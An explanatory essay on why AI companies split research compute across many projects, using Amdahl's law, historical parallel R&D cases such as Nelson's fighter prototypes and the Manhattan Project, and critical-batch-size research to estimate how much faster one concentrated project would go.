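# Concentrating compute on one research project: why AI companies run many at once, and how much faster one would go

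## What would it mean to put all the compute on one project?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, own or rent very large numbers of specialised chips. They use some to answer customers' requests, and others to train new models and run experiments that help researchers decide how to build the next one. *Research compute* means the chips and running time used for research and training. A company has a limited amount of it, and in practice divides it among many projects at once. It could instead give all of it to one project and make the others wait until that one finishes. How much sooner would the chosen project finish, and what would the company's other research lose?

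### The steps of a research project

An *experiment* is a single training or evaluation run done to learn something. A *project* is a series of experiments, and the work around them, aimed at one improvement, such as a way for a model to handle long documents with less compute or a better mixture of training text. Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Google's Gemini models, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024 that a researcher has an idea, tries it on models of increasing size, and works out what went wrong. He thought most people would be surprised by how much of the effort goes into working out what went wrong. Someone also has to write the code before the first test. An idea that survives the larger tests goes into the final training run, the long and expensive one that produces the model a company releases.

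Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the same work into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Most of these tasks barely use the chips.

The leading companies publish few details of how long each step takes or what it costs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and releases open AI models, has published more. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company made SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the team's standard test run, a model with 1 billion parameters learned from 45 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which took about a day and a half on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The team ran more than 100 tests of various kinds. The main training run used 276,480 chip-hours. Tests and debugging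 used another 161,280, more than a third of the total.

The order of the tests matters as much as their number, because the team changed one thing at a time. When a change helped, they added it to the standard design and tested the next change against the new standard, so each experiment had to wait until someone had read the previous result. A team in a hurry could test many changes at once against the same starting point, but the parts of a model interact, and two changes that each help alone may not help together.

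### Three uses for extra compute

A project that suddenly received many times its current number of chips could run each experiment faster, run larger experiments, or run more experiments at once.

The SmolLM3 figures illustrate the difference between running each test faster and running more tests at once. The team had 192 chips for its tests, enough for 24 groups of eight. With one standard test on each group, 24 results would arrive together after a day and a half. The team could instead spread each test over all 192 chips. If that worked perfectly, each test would finish in about an hour and a half, and 24 in a row would take the same day and a half. But the researcher could use the first result to choose the second test, which is a large advantage when each step depends on the last.

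In a June 2017 email, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly and rated running many in parallel as much less useful. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Sutskever gave no data for the 95%, and the same email, sent to Elon Musk among others, argued that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics chips within two months. The figure is best read as an experienced researcher's opinion, given while he was asking for hardware.

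A month later he wrote that breakthroughs had historically come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. With longer runs, he said, people lose track of what they were doing, and with shorter ones "you'll just use a bigger model". If he was right, researchers tend to use extra compute to train bigger models, so the experiment still takes a week and the project finishes no earlier.

Researchers have a good reason to want larger experiments. Douglas said that changes which help a small model can hurt a large one, and that nobody knows in advance whether a trend will hold. Hugging Face found that a change that does harm at small scale can safely be discarded, while one that helps needs a longer test on something closer to the final model. The developers of Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion parameters, ran some of their tests on a model with only 3 billion. Larger experiments therefore give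 better evidence and may save a project from an expensive mistake later, but they do not in themselves make it produce a result sooner.

The remaining option is to run more experiments at once, which shortens a project only if it has several useful experiments that don't depend on one another. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that extra compute mostly helps in this way. Experiments have what he calls serial depth, meaning that some of their computations must wait for earlier ones. He writes that more chips allow more streams of experiments, but that shortening each stream takes a technological advance such as faster chips.

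This seems to contradict Sutskever, who was excited because a big cluster had become able to run one large experiment quickly. Both can be right if spreading a run over more chips works well up to some point and then stops working. The disagreement would then be about where today's experiments are relative to that point.

### Latency and throughput

A launderette with one washing machine and a one-hour cycle can wash one load an hour. With ten machines, it can wash ten. A customer with a single load still waits an hour, and splitting the clothes among all ten machines won't help, because the cycle takes an hour however small the load is.

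The hour the customer waits is the *latency*, and the number of loads per hour is the *throughput*. Extra machines raised the launderette's throughput tenfold but did not change its latency. For AI research, latency is the calendar time from the start of a project to its result, and throughput is the number of projects a company finishes per month.

People who talk about research speed often don't distinguish the speed of a whole programme from the speed of a single project. Douglas guessed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that ten times the compute would make the Gemini programme perhaps five times faster. A programme can use new chips to run additional projects, so his guess could be correct even if no single Gemini project would finish five times sooner.

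### How to express the gain

Two formulas are useful for describing how a project's speed responds to compute. The simpler one uses a single number, the *compute exponent* *a*. If a project gets *k* times the compute, then

speedup = *k*^*a*

With *a* = 1, scaling is perfect, so ten times the compute makes the project ten times faster. With *a* = 0.5, the same increase makes it about 3.2 times faster, and with *a* = 0, the extra compute doesn't make it faster.

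The other formula starts from the steps of the project. Call the share of its time that extra compute cannot shorten the *serial part*, *s*. It includes thinking, coding and reading results, along with any stretch of a training run that more chips cannot compress. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, is then

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Suppose a project takes ten weeks and 40% of that time is serial work, which extra chips can't speed up. Ten times the compute would cut the other six weeks to 0.6, so the project would take 4.6 weeks and go about 2.2 times as fast. Even unlimited compute would leave the four serial weeks, so the project could go at most 2.5 times as fast.

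Even that overestimates the speedup, because the formula assumes that everything outside the serial part scales perfectly. It also assumes the list of work stays fixed, which is false if researchers respond to new chips by running bigger experiments.

| Compute multiplied by | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 0.5 | 10% serial | 40% serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
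| 100 | 100 | 25 | 10 | 9.2 | 2.46 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

An exponent of 0.5 and a serial part of 40% give almost the same speedup when compute doubles, but the speedups differ by a factor of four when compute increases a hundredfold. Measuring only the effect of doubling a project's chips therefore wouldn't show which description was right, and a company that moved everything to one project might multiply that project's compute by far more than two. An exponent summarizes the speedup fairly well over the range where it was measured, but relying on it beyond that range is risky.

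Focusing on one project at a time would slow the company's research overall. If the company runs ten projects like the ten-week one at once, each with a tenth of the research compute, they all finish in week ten, for an average of one result per week. If it runs them one after another, each with all the research compute, the first finishes after 4.6 weeks and the tenth after 46. The first project is 2.2 times faster, but the company's throughput falls by 78%.

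The loss comes from idle chips. If the serial part is all human work, all the company's research chips sit idle for four of every 4.6 weeks. Any sensible manager would lend them to another project during those weeks, and the company would then be running several projects at once again.

If scaling were perfect, concentrating compute would be the better choice. Each project would take one week with all the chips, so the company would still have ten results by week ten, and nine of them would have come early. Compared with splitting compute into *k* equal shares, concentrating it makes the chosen project *k*^*a* times faster and multiplies the company's throughput by *k*^(*a* − 1), where *a* is the scaling exponent. Throughput stays the same when *a* = 1 and falls when *a* is smaller.

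### Why forecasters should care

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher. If a company builds one, the number of its researchers could grow much faster than its stock of chips, and forecasts of what happens next depend heavily on how much limited compute would slow them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a model in which a fixed stock of compute can limit the speed of progress, however many AI researchers there are and however fast they think.

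Some evidence suggests that compute does limit research. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute grew at its usual rate. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main obstacle to faster progress.

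The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own professional networks, in March 2024. The answers about coding are probably the most out of date. Interviewees said that coding time usually held back small experiments, but Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its production codebase, according to Anthropic figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*.

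The interviewers asked separately about a single project and about the overall pace of progress, and the answers differ. One researcher conservatively estimated that the AI copies would make a project 8 to 11 times faster, but expected 60 years of general progress to fit into three, a factor of 20.

Complaints about "running time" can also refer to two different problems. One interviewee said that a backlog of tasks was already waiting for compute. This is a throughput problem, and a project given all the company's chips would avoid it. But an experiment can also take a week because its steps must run one after another, and it would still take a week with all the chips. Concentrating compute would therefore help much only when experiments are delayed by the queue.

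If compute is what limits AI research, giving all of it to one project should speed that project up greatly, and it is odd that companies don't do this more often for the work they consider most urgent. If the extra compute would help only a little, something other than the number of chips limits that project, even while the company as a whole is short of them.

It then matters for forecasts whether AI researchers could remove that other limit. They could plausibly cut the days that people spend writing code and reading results, but they would have a harder time with steps that must happen in order. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. AI researchers might invent tools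 that shorten the rounds. In his view, how quickly they could do so is an important empirical question that has barely been studied.

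## Why back several approaches when only some will work?

The ten-week project in the earlier examples always succeeded. Real research projects often fail, and the people choosing among them can't reliably tell beforehand which will. A company that gives all its research compute to one project may simply find out sooner that the project doesn't work.

Suppose ten approaches to the same problem each have a 20% chance of working, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one works is about 89%. Each approach adds less to that chance than the one before, from 20 percentage points for the first to 2.7 for the tenth.

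That 89% depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose all ten approaches rely on the same assumption, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each approach works 40% of the time, and if it is false, none of them works. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 50%, roughly the same as for three independent approaches. Adding more approaches that rely on the same assumption could not raise it above 50%. If the approaches always succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is only 20%, the same as for a single approach.

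The average number of successes is two in all of these cases, so correlated failures matter a great deal to a company that needs one solution to one problem, and much less to a company that can use every success.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied this problem in the 1950s. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued for running competing projects during the early, cheap stages of development. He thought this worked best when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

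His better-known 1961 article on the subject gives a numerical example, which *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) restates and extends. An air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and flight tests then show whether the design is good or poor. The chance that it is good is 40%. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one another $100 million and 50 months.

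| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Total if a month's delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million of later development on average, because it raises the chance of having a good design from 40% to 64%. A third is worth buying only if delay also costs money. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost $1 million, which makes building three at once the best choice. RAND's researchers found more generally that extra trials were worth much less beyond three or four, according to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011).

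Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out the option in the last row of the table. The air force could build one prototype, develop it if the design is good, and otherwise drop it and start another. This plan costs the least but takes the longest. It is the best plan in the table if each month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

In this example, a prototype takes at least 20 months, however much is spent on it. In the terms used for compute, the exponent *a* is zero, so building several prototypes at once doesn't slow any of them down. Nelson knew that spending more could sometimes speed up a project, and in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* he advised organisations in a hurry to run more projects in parallel and also spend faster on each one. An air force with a bigger budget can do both, but a company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between them.

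### One at a time, with all the chips

Suppose the ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, would each take ten weeks on a tenth of the company's research compute. If the company runs them all at once, it has ten results in week ten. It could instead give all its research compute to one approach at a time and stop at the first success. On average, it would try about 4.5 approaches before succeeding or running out.

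With perfect scaling, each approach would take one week, so the search would take 4.5 weeks on average, with the same 89% chance of success. Concentrating compute is much faster in this case, even though the company doesn't know which approach will work. With an exponent of 0.5, each approach would take 3.2 weeks and the search would take about 14 weeks, so running them all at once is faster. The two plans take the same time on average when the exponent *a* is about 0.65.

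Uncertainty is therefore a reason to be willing to try several approaches, but it doesn't by itself justify trying them at the same time. That makes sense only if extra compute is also fairly bad at speeding up a single approach, and how bad it has to be depends on each approach's chance of success. If each has a 50% chance, the company tries only two on average, and concentration is better whenever *a* is above 0.3. If each has a 5% chance, it tries eight on average, and concentration is better only if *a* is at least 0.9.

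These figures measure the time until the first success, not the time to finish all ten approaches. With an exponent of 0.65, a company would need 22 weeks to finish all ten one by one, but only ten weeks if it ran them together. If the approaches solve different problems, so that every success is worth having, the company would lose a lot by concentrating. Scherer also found that the case for parallel work gets stronger when second and third successes still have value.

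A company that does search one at a time must decide where to start. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. She knows what it costs to open each box and how likely it is to contain various rewards, and in the end she keeps only the best reward she has found. Weitzman showed that she should work out a number *z* for each box, which he called its reservation price. If waiting costs nothing, *z* solves

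*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)]

where *c* is the cost of opening the box, *x* is the unknown reward, and E means the average over the possible rewards. If Pandora already holds a reward worth exactly *z*, the average improvement from opening the box just equals its cost. She should open the box with the highest *z* first, and stop once she holds something better than the *z* of every box still closed.

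The order can be surprising. Weitzman gives the example of a research department with two possible production technologies, of which it will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and will save 240 with a 20% chance, and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper, safer and better on average, with an expected saving of 77.5 against 48. But if we ignore the cost of waiting, the formula gives

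alpha: 15 = 0.5 × (100 − *z*), so *z* = 70

omega: 20 = 0.2 × (240 − *z*), so *z* = 140

The department should develop omega first. Omega works one time in five, and the department then saves the 15 that alpha would have cost. If the department starts with alpha, omega is still worth trying whatever alpha turns out to save, so it always pays for both. The expected net gain is 78 starting with omega and 75 starting with alpha. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for why the apparently worse option comes first.

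In Weitzman's own version, the interest rate is 10% per period, and omega takes two periods to develop while alpha takes one. Starting with omega, the slow long shot, is still better, but only by 56.3 to 55.9, because the delay removes nearly all of its advantage.

If every success is worth the same amount *R* and each box has a chance *p* of containing one, the formula reduces to *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*. Pandora should then start with the box that has the highest chance of success per dollar or, for an AI company, per hour of chip time.

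Weitzman left out parallel search. He thought his results might still be a useful guide there, but admitted that this might be wishful thinking. He also left out cases where opening one box tells you something about the others, and thought it would be difficult to find a simple rule for most of them. The second omission is serious for AI research, because people often run an experiment to find out which one to run next.

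According to *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, parallel tests finish sooner than sequential ones, but a designer needs more of them because there is no learning between tests. Suppose a team wants the highest learning rate (the size of the adjustment a model makes at each training step) at which training stays stable, and has 15 settings to choose from. Testing all 15 at once takes one round. Testing the middle setting first, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on, takes four rounds but only four tests. Finishing in one round instead of four therefore uses nearly four times as much compute. The team could also run three tests at a time, which would take two rounds and six tests.

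Such mixtures of parallel and sequential work often do well. Scherer calculated the cheapest way to reach a 95% chance of success within six periods, using projects that each have a 5% chance. The best plan starts with six projects and, as long as none succeeds, tries 7 new ones in the next period, then 8, 10, 12 and finally 17. In another of his calculations, splitting the trials into two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, but a third or fourth round added little.

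### How much better is the best of many ideas?

So far we have assumed that each approach either works or fails. Many ideas in AI research help, but by different amounts, and a company wants the ones that help most. The value of testing more ideas then depends on how those amounts vary.

If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), most ideas are close to average and very good ones are extremely rare. The best of 10 ideas will on average be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. Testing 90 more improves the expected best by one standard deviation, and testing another 900 improves it by only 0.7.

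The last column below uses a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. In this one, the chance that an idea is worth more than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*².

| Ideas tested | Bell curve: best idea, in standard deviations above average | Heavy tail: best idea, as a multiple of the average idea |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 28 |

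Under the heavy-tailed distribution, testing ten times as many ideas roughly triples the value of the best one, no matter how many the company has already tested.

Profits from commercial innovation seem to be heavy-tailed. Scherer reports studies in which the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the total. He also simulated research as throwing darts at a board with 100 payoffs drawn from a skewed distribution. The average payoff was about $7,000, and the largest on each board averaged about $335,000. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, adding throws stayed worthwhile up to 100, the most he tried. At $8,000 a throw, the best number was about 20. But profits depend on markets as well as on research, so this is weak evidence about how much individual training ideas help a model.

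The figures in both columns of the table also hold only if testing identifies the best idea, and small tests are sometimes wrong. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, and both follow bell curves, the expected gain halves. The top scorer out of 100 ideas would then be expected to be 1.25 standard deviations better than average, which is worse than the best of ten ideas tested perfectly. Even choosing from 1,000 would give only 1.6. A company in this position would do better to spend its compute on testing fewer ideas properly.

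### Concentrating in stages

A company can test many approaches with a little compute each, then spend more on the few that do best. *Successive halving* is a simple procedure for this. The company divides part of its budget equally among all the candidates, sees how they do, drops the worse half, and repeats with the remaining candidates until one is left. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) credits the procedure to Karnin and colleagues (2013) and applies it to choosing the settings of a training run.

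With 16 ideas there are four rounds, and each round uses a quarter of the budget.

| Round | Ideas still running | Share of the whole budget each idea gets | Running total for a survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 8 | 2/64 | 3/64 |
| 3 | 4 | 4/64 | 7/64 |
| 4 | 2 | 8/64 | 15/64 |

The winner receives 15/64 of the budget (23%), compared with 4/64 under an equal split. The eight ideas that drop out first together use only an eighth of the budget. *Efficient and Generalizable Tuning Strategies for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2021) notes that the most promising candidates get exponentially more compute.

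This concentrates compute, but only after the company has learned something about the ideas. If the rounds are equally long, each surviving idea's share of the compute in use rises from a sixteenth in the first round to half in the last. It is unclear whether the survivors also finish sooner, because the procedure only divides up a budget, and the extra compute may go to a longer or larger test that takes just as much calendar time.

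A team that doesn't know how large a budget it needs can start with a small one and double it until the procedure succeeds. At worst, this uses twice as much as the team would have used if it had known the right budget from the start.

Successive halving works badly when early results are a poor guide to later ones. If the best idea has a 90% chance of surviving each cut, it has only a 66% chance of surviving all four. An idea that helps only at large scale may well be cut in the first round.

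AI developers test ideas in much the same way. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face tried changes on a smaller model first, and the final run took 63% of all the chip time. That is a larger share than the 23% that the winner gets in successive halving with 16 ideas. Scherer gives an older example from chemistry. In 1934 DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon, and took five of them further. But DuPont was looking for one material, while a team training a model can keep every change that passes its tests and combine them in the final run, as long as they work together. The team therefore uses the early rounds mostly to rule out bad ideas with little compute.

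### Several routes to the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a famous case of parallel research. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which had to be made in a nuclear reactor. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010*, scientists were considering four processes by May 1942. Three would separate uranium-235, using gaseous diffusion, centrifuges or electromagnets, and the fourth would make plutonium in a reactor. On 23 May the committee in charge could not find a clear favourite, so it recommended pushing all four towards production as fast as possible.

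Over the next few months, opinions of the four changed repeatedly. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth recalled in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that the centrifuge had once looked likely to be the best way to separate uranium. By late October James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, was calling it the "weakest horse", according to the Nuclear Museum. The test machines vibrated so badly that parts kept failing, and on 12 November the programme's leaders cancelled the centrifuge work. That autumn the scientific committee also considered pursuing only the electromagnetic method, until Conant talked them out of it. A few weeks later a review panel ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted the electromagnetic method.

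Both remaining uranium methods then ran into trouble. Gaseous diffusion needed a porous barrier that nobody could make well enough, and in late summer 1943 the programme scaled the plant back to producing partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant to finish. In December General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme, shut down the first electromagnetic unit because its magnet coils were short-circuiting. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Groves then added thermal diffusion, which his colleagues had passed over in 1942, and in September gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant running.

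The programme ended up using three separation methods together to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Lenfle argues that this doesn't fit the usual theory, in which managers run several trials and then pick a winner. Groves combined methods that were too weak on their own, and added a new one partway through. Given how 1943 and 1944 went, keeping only one uranium method would probably have delayed the uranium.

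Having several routes helped less with a problem that affected all of them. In July 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory, warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated, so every route had to produce more. Correlated failures of this kind make ten approaches worth about three independent ones.

The Manhattan Project is also an extreme case. Its leaders thought Germany might build a bomb first, so time was extremely valuable, and they had plenty of money, eventually spending about $2.2 billion. The routes competed for scarce materials, but unlike at a company dividing a fixed stock of chips, adding one did not automatically take an equal amount of resources from the rest. And people remember the project because it succeeded, so we can't infer from it how often backing several approaches is worthwhile.

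### Is it better to run fewer, bigger experiments?

Sutskever's claim that 95% of progress comes from running big experiments quickly seems to contradict most of this. In the email, which OpenAI dates to 12 June 2017, he explained that a large cluster used to let its owner run more experiments but couldn't make a single large experiment fast, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, he wrote, so it could be 100 times bigger without taking much longer.

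The arithmetic above suggests he would be right if the values of ideas follow something like a bell curve and small tests are unreliable, because running many more small experiments then gains little. He would also be right when a team already has an approach that works and mainly needs to scale it up, as with OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2. Sutskever wrote that the full five-player game would need fewer experiments, each at least ten times larger, and a month later he reported that every extra day of training made the program stronger.

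His forecasts from that summer have a mixed record. He expected to solve one-against-one Dota within a month, and it took two months for OpenAI's program to beat the world's best players, which it did on 11 August. He also thought robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, which was far too optimistic.

The 95% figure also fits poorly with how developers have worked since. Hugging Face, which built SmolLM3, and the developers of Kimi K2 both used tests on smaller models to help decide what to put into their big runs, so it makes little sense to give the big run nearly all the credit. SmolLM3 is a small model, though, and the compute budgets of the largest companies would be a better test.

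Sutskever's plans were less one-sided than the email. In July 2017 he wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, but also from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020, because it was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". That is about eight times as many chips for nearly four times as many people. If each person kept running the same number of experiments, each experiment could use only a little over twice as many chips, and the rest of the new chips would go to trying more ideas.

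## How much faster does a single training run go with more chips?

A training run changes a model's parameters in many small steps. In each step, the chips run a *batch* of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted the tokens (the *loss*), and calculate how to change each parameter to reduce that loss (the *gradient*). A rule called the *optimiser* then uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. Each step needs the adjusted model from the step before, so a run of 100,000 steps takes at least 100,000 times as long as the fastest possible step. This dependence between steps is one source of what Trammell calls serial depth.

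The work inside a step also has to happen in order. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The text passes through the layers from first to last, and then the gradient calculation goes through them in reverse.

Extra chips can finish each step sooner, or they can process more text per step so that the run needs fewer steps. Both methods work well up to a point.

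### Dividing a step among chips

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, lists four ways to divide a training run among chips. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process part of the batch and then combine their gradients. In tensor parallelism, chips share the large multiplications inside a layer and swap partial results. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks, called experts, and different chips can hold different experts.

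The assembly line has to fill up before every station has work. In a simple pipeline with *p* stations and *m* pieces of work, chips sit idle for a fraction (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time. With eight stations, that is 47% for eight pieces and 10% for 64. Newer schedules can remove the idle time, but they need about twice as many pieces as stations. Since the pieces come from cutting up the batch, using many chips efficiently usually requires a large batch.

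### The critical batch size

A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction, as a poll of 50 people gives a noisy estimate of an election result. A larger batch gives a better estimate, so the optimiser can make a larger adjustment. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more text to the batch barely changes it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Suppose the optimiser moves the parameters a distance *e* along the estimated gradient. The expected fall in the loss is then about

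fall = *e* × *g* − ½ × *e*² × (*h* + *n*/*B*)

where *B* is the batch size, *g* is the squared size of the true gradient, *h* measures how sharply the loss curves along it, and *n* measures the noise from a single example. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise makes worse. The best distance is *g*/(*h* + *n*/*B*), and the fall in loss is then

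fall = (*g*²/2*h*) / (1 + (*n*/*h*)/*B*)

Even an infinite batch can't reduce the loss by more than *g*²/2*h* in one step. When *B* equals *n*/*h*, the step achieves half of that. If this ratio stayed the same throughout the run, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss would be

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

and multiplying by the batch size gives the total data processed:

data = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

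S_min is the number of steps a run with an enormous batch would need, and E_min is the amount of data a run with a tiny batch would need. The critical batch size, B_crit, equals E_min/S_min. This ratio changes during training, so researchers find B_crit by fitting these formulas to whole runs.

Suppose a team raises its batch size from a quarter of B_crit to four times B_crit. It needs 16 times as many chips to process each batch in the same time. The number of steps falls from 5 × S_min to 1.25 × S_min, so the run finishes in a quarter of the time. The data it processes rises from 1.25 × E_min to 5 × E_min, so the run uses four times as much compute. In the time those chips take to finish four such runs one after another, they could finish 16 runs side by side at the smaller batch size.

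| Batch, as a multiple of B_crit | Steps, as a multiple of S_min | Data, as a multiple of E_min | Compute exponent for a small further increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 17 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 | 0.06 |

This is Amdahl's law in another form, with a serial fraction of B/(B + B_crit). A run at a quarter of B_crit behaves as if 20% of it were serial, so it can go at most five times as fast. A run already at B_crit can go at most twice as fast.

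The curve of steps against batch size is smooth, so returns diminish gradually around B_crit. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) criticises the common practice of looking for a kink in this curve. The relevant test is whether doubling the batch size still halves the number of steps. If it doesn't, returns are already diminishing.

McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions", but it held up fairly well on eight tasks, including image recognition, text and video games. The noise they measured predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to explain why a program learning Dota 2 could use batches of millions while image recognition could use only tens of thousands, but too rough for a company to use in deciding how many chips to buy.

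### How the critical batch size grows

Later studies have measured it directly for language models. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data and doesn't depend on the size of the model. They compare their result with a formula from Zhang and colleagues (2024), who used quite different training methods and got nearly the same growth rate:

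critical batch = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens. This gives 1.1 million tokens per batch for a run on 10 billion tokens, and 10 million for a run on a trillion. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition of "critical", the batch at which a run needs 20% more data than the minimum, not twice as much. By the 2018 formulas, that happens at a fifth of B_crit, so B_crit for the trillion-token run would be about 50 million.

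A run with ten times as much data has a critical batch size about three times as large and needs about 3.4 times as many steps. Larger runs can therefore use more chips, but they also have more steps to do in sequence.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, also found that the relationship between steps and batch size hardly changes with model size but shifts with the amount of data. He points out a flaw in the 2018 formula, which implies that the most efficient batch is a single example. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, very small batches do worse. The best batch size grows with the amount of data to the power 0.57. The largest batch that wastes no more than 5% of compute is about four times the smallest, so a team using the smallest could use about four times as many chips and stay within that limit.

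The critical batch size also changes within a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that it is close to zero at the start, rises quickly and then levels off, in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. A run that started with small batches and enlarged them later reached a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. If each step took the same time, the run would be about 1.75 times faster. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the simplified noise measure from 2018 can be orders of magnitude lower than such direct measurements. Anyone who relied on it may have greatly underestimated how many extra chips could speed up training.

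Better optimisers seem to raise the limit too. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) compared a newer optimiser, Muon, with AdamW on a 320-million-parameter model. Muon's critical batch size was similar or larger, and its advantage in loss grew with batch size. At NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues tested much larger models in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). Training with Muon or another optimiser, SOAP, remained efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW did worse.

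Those tests included mixture-of-experts models, in which each expert processes only a small part of the batch. The largest had 72 billion parameters and sent each token to six of 512 experts, so with a batch of 100 million tokens an average expert would process about 1.2 million. The parts of the model that every token passes through still have to train on all 100 million, and the choice of optimiser matters most for those parts.

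A team can also shorten a training run by training a smaller model on more data. Bergsma and colleagues found that when both used large batches, a model with 266 million parameters and 80 training tokens per parameter needed less time and less compute than one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. The smaller model takes less time per step, and its larger dataset allows a larger batch.

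### The time chips spend communicating

The batch calculation assumed that a step takes the same time when the batch and the number of chips grow together. But chips also have to exchange data, which becomes a serious problem when a team can't enlarge the batch and has to split the same work into smaller pieces.

The multiplication in one layer can be pictured as a cube whose volume is the arithmetic and whose surface area is the data that chips must move. If eight times as many chips share the cube, each gets an eighth of the volume but a quarter of the surface area, so the arithmetic takes an eighth as long and moving the data takes a quarter as long. Once moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, eight times as many chips make the training step only four times faster, which is a compute exponent of 0.67. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's range corresponds to exponents of 0.67 to 0.75,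 depending on how many ways the chips divide the work.

Measurements are close to that. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) compared training on 2 machines with training on 32, keeping the batch at 32 examples. The share of the chips' arithmetic capacity in use fell from 40% to less than 15%, so 16 times as many chips gave less than six times the speed, an exponent below 0.65. Going from 512 to 2,048 chips, with models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, reduced the share in use by more than 30%. If that is a relative fall rather than a fall in percentage points, the exponent was below 0.74.

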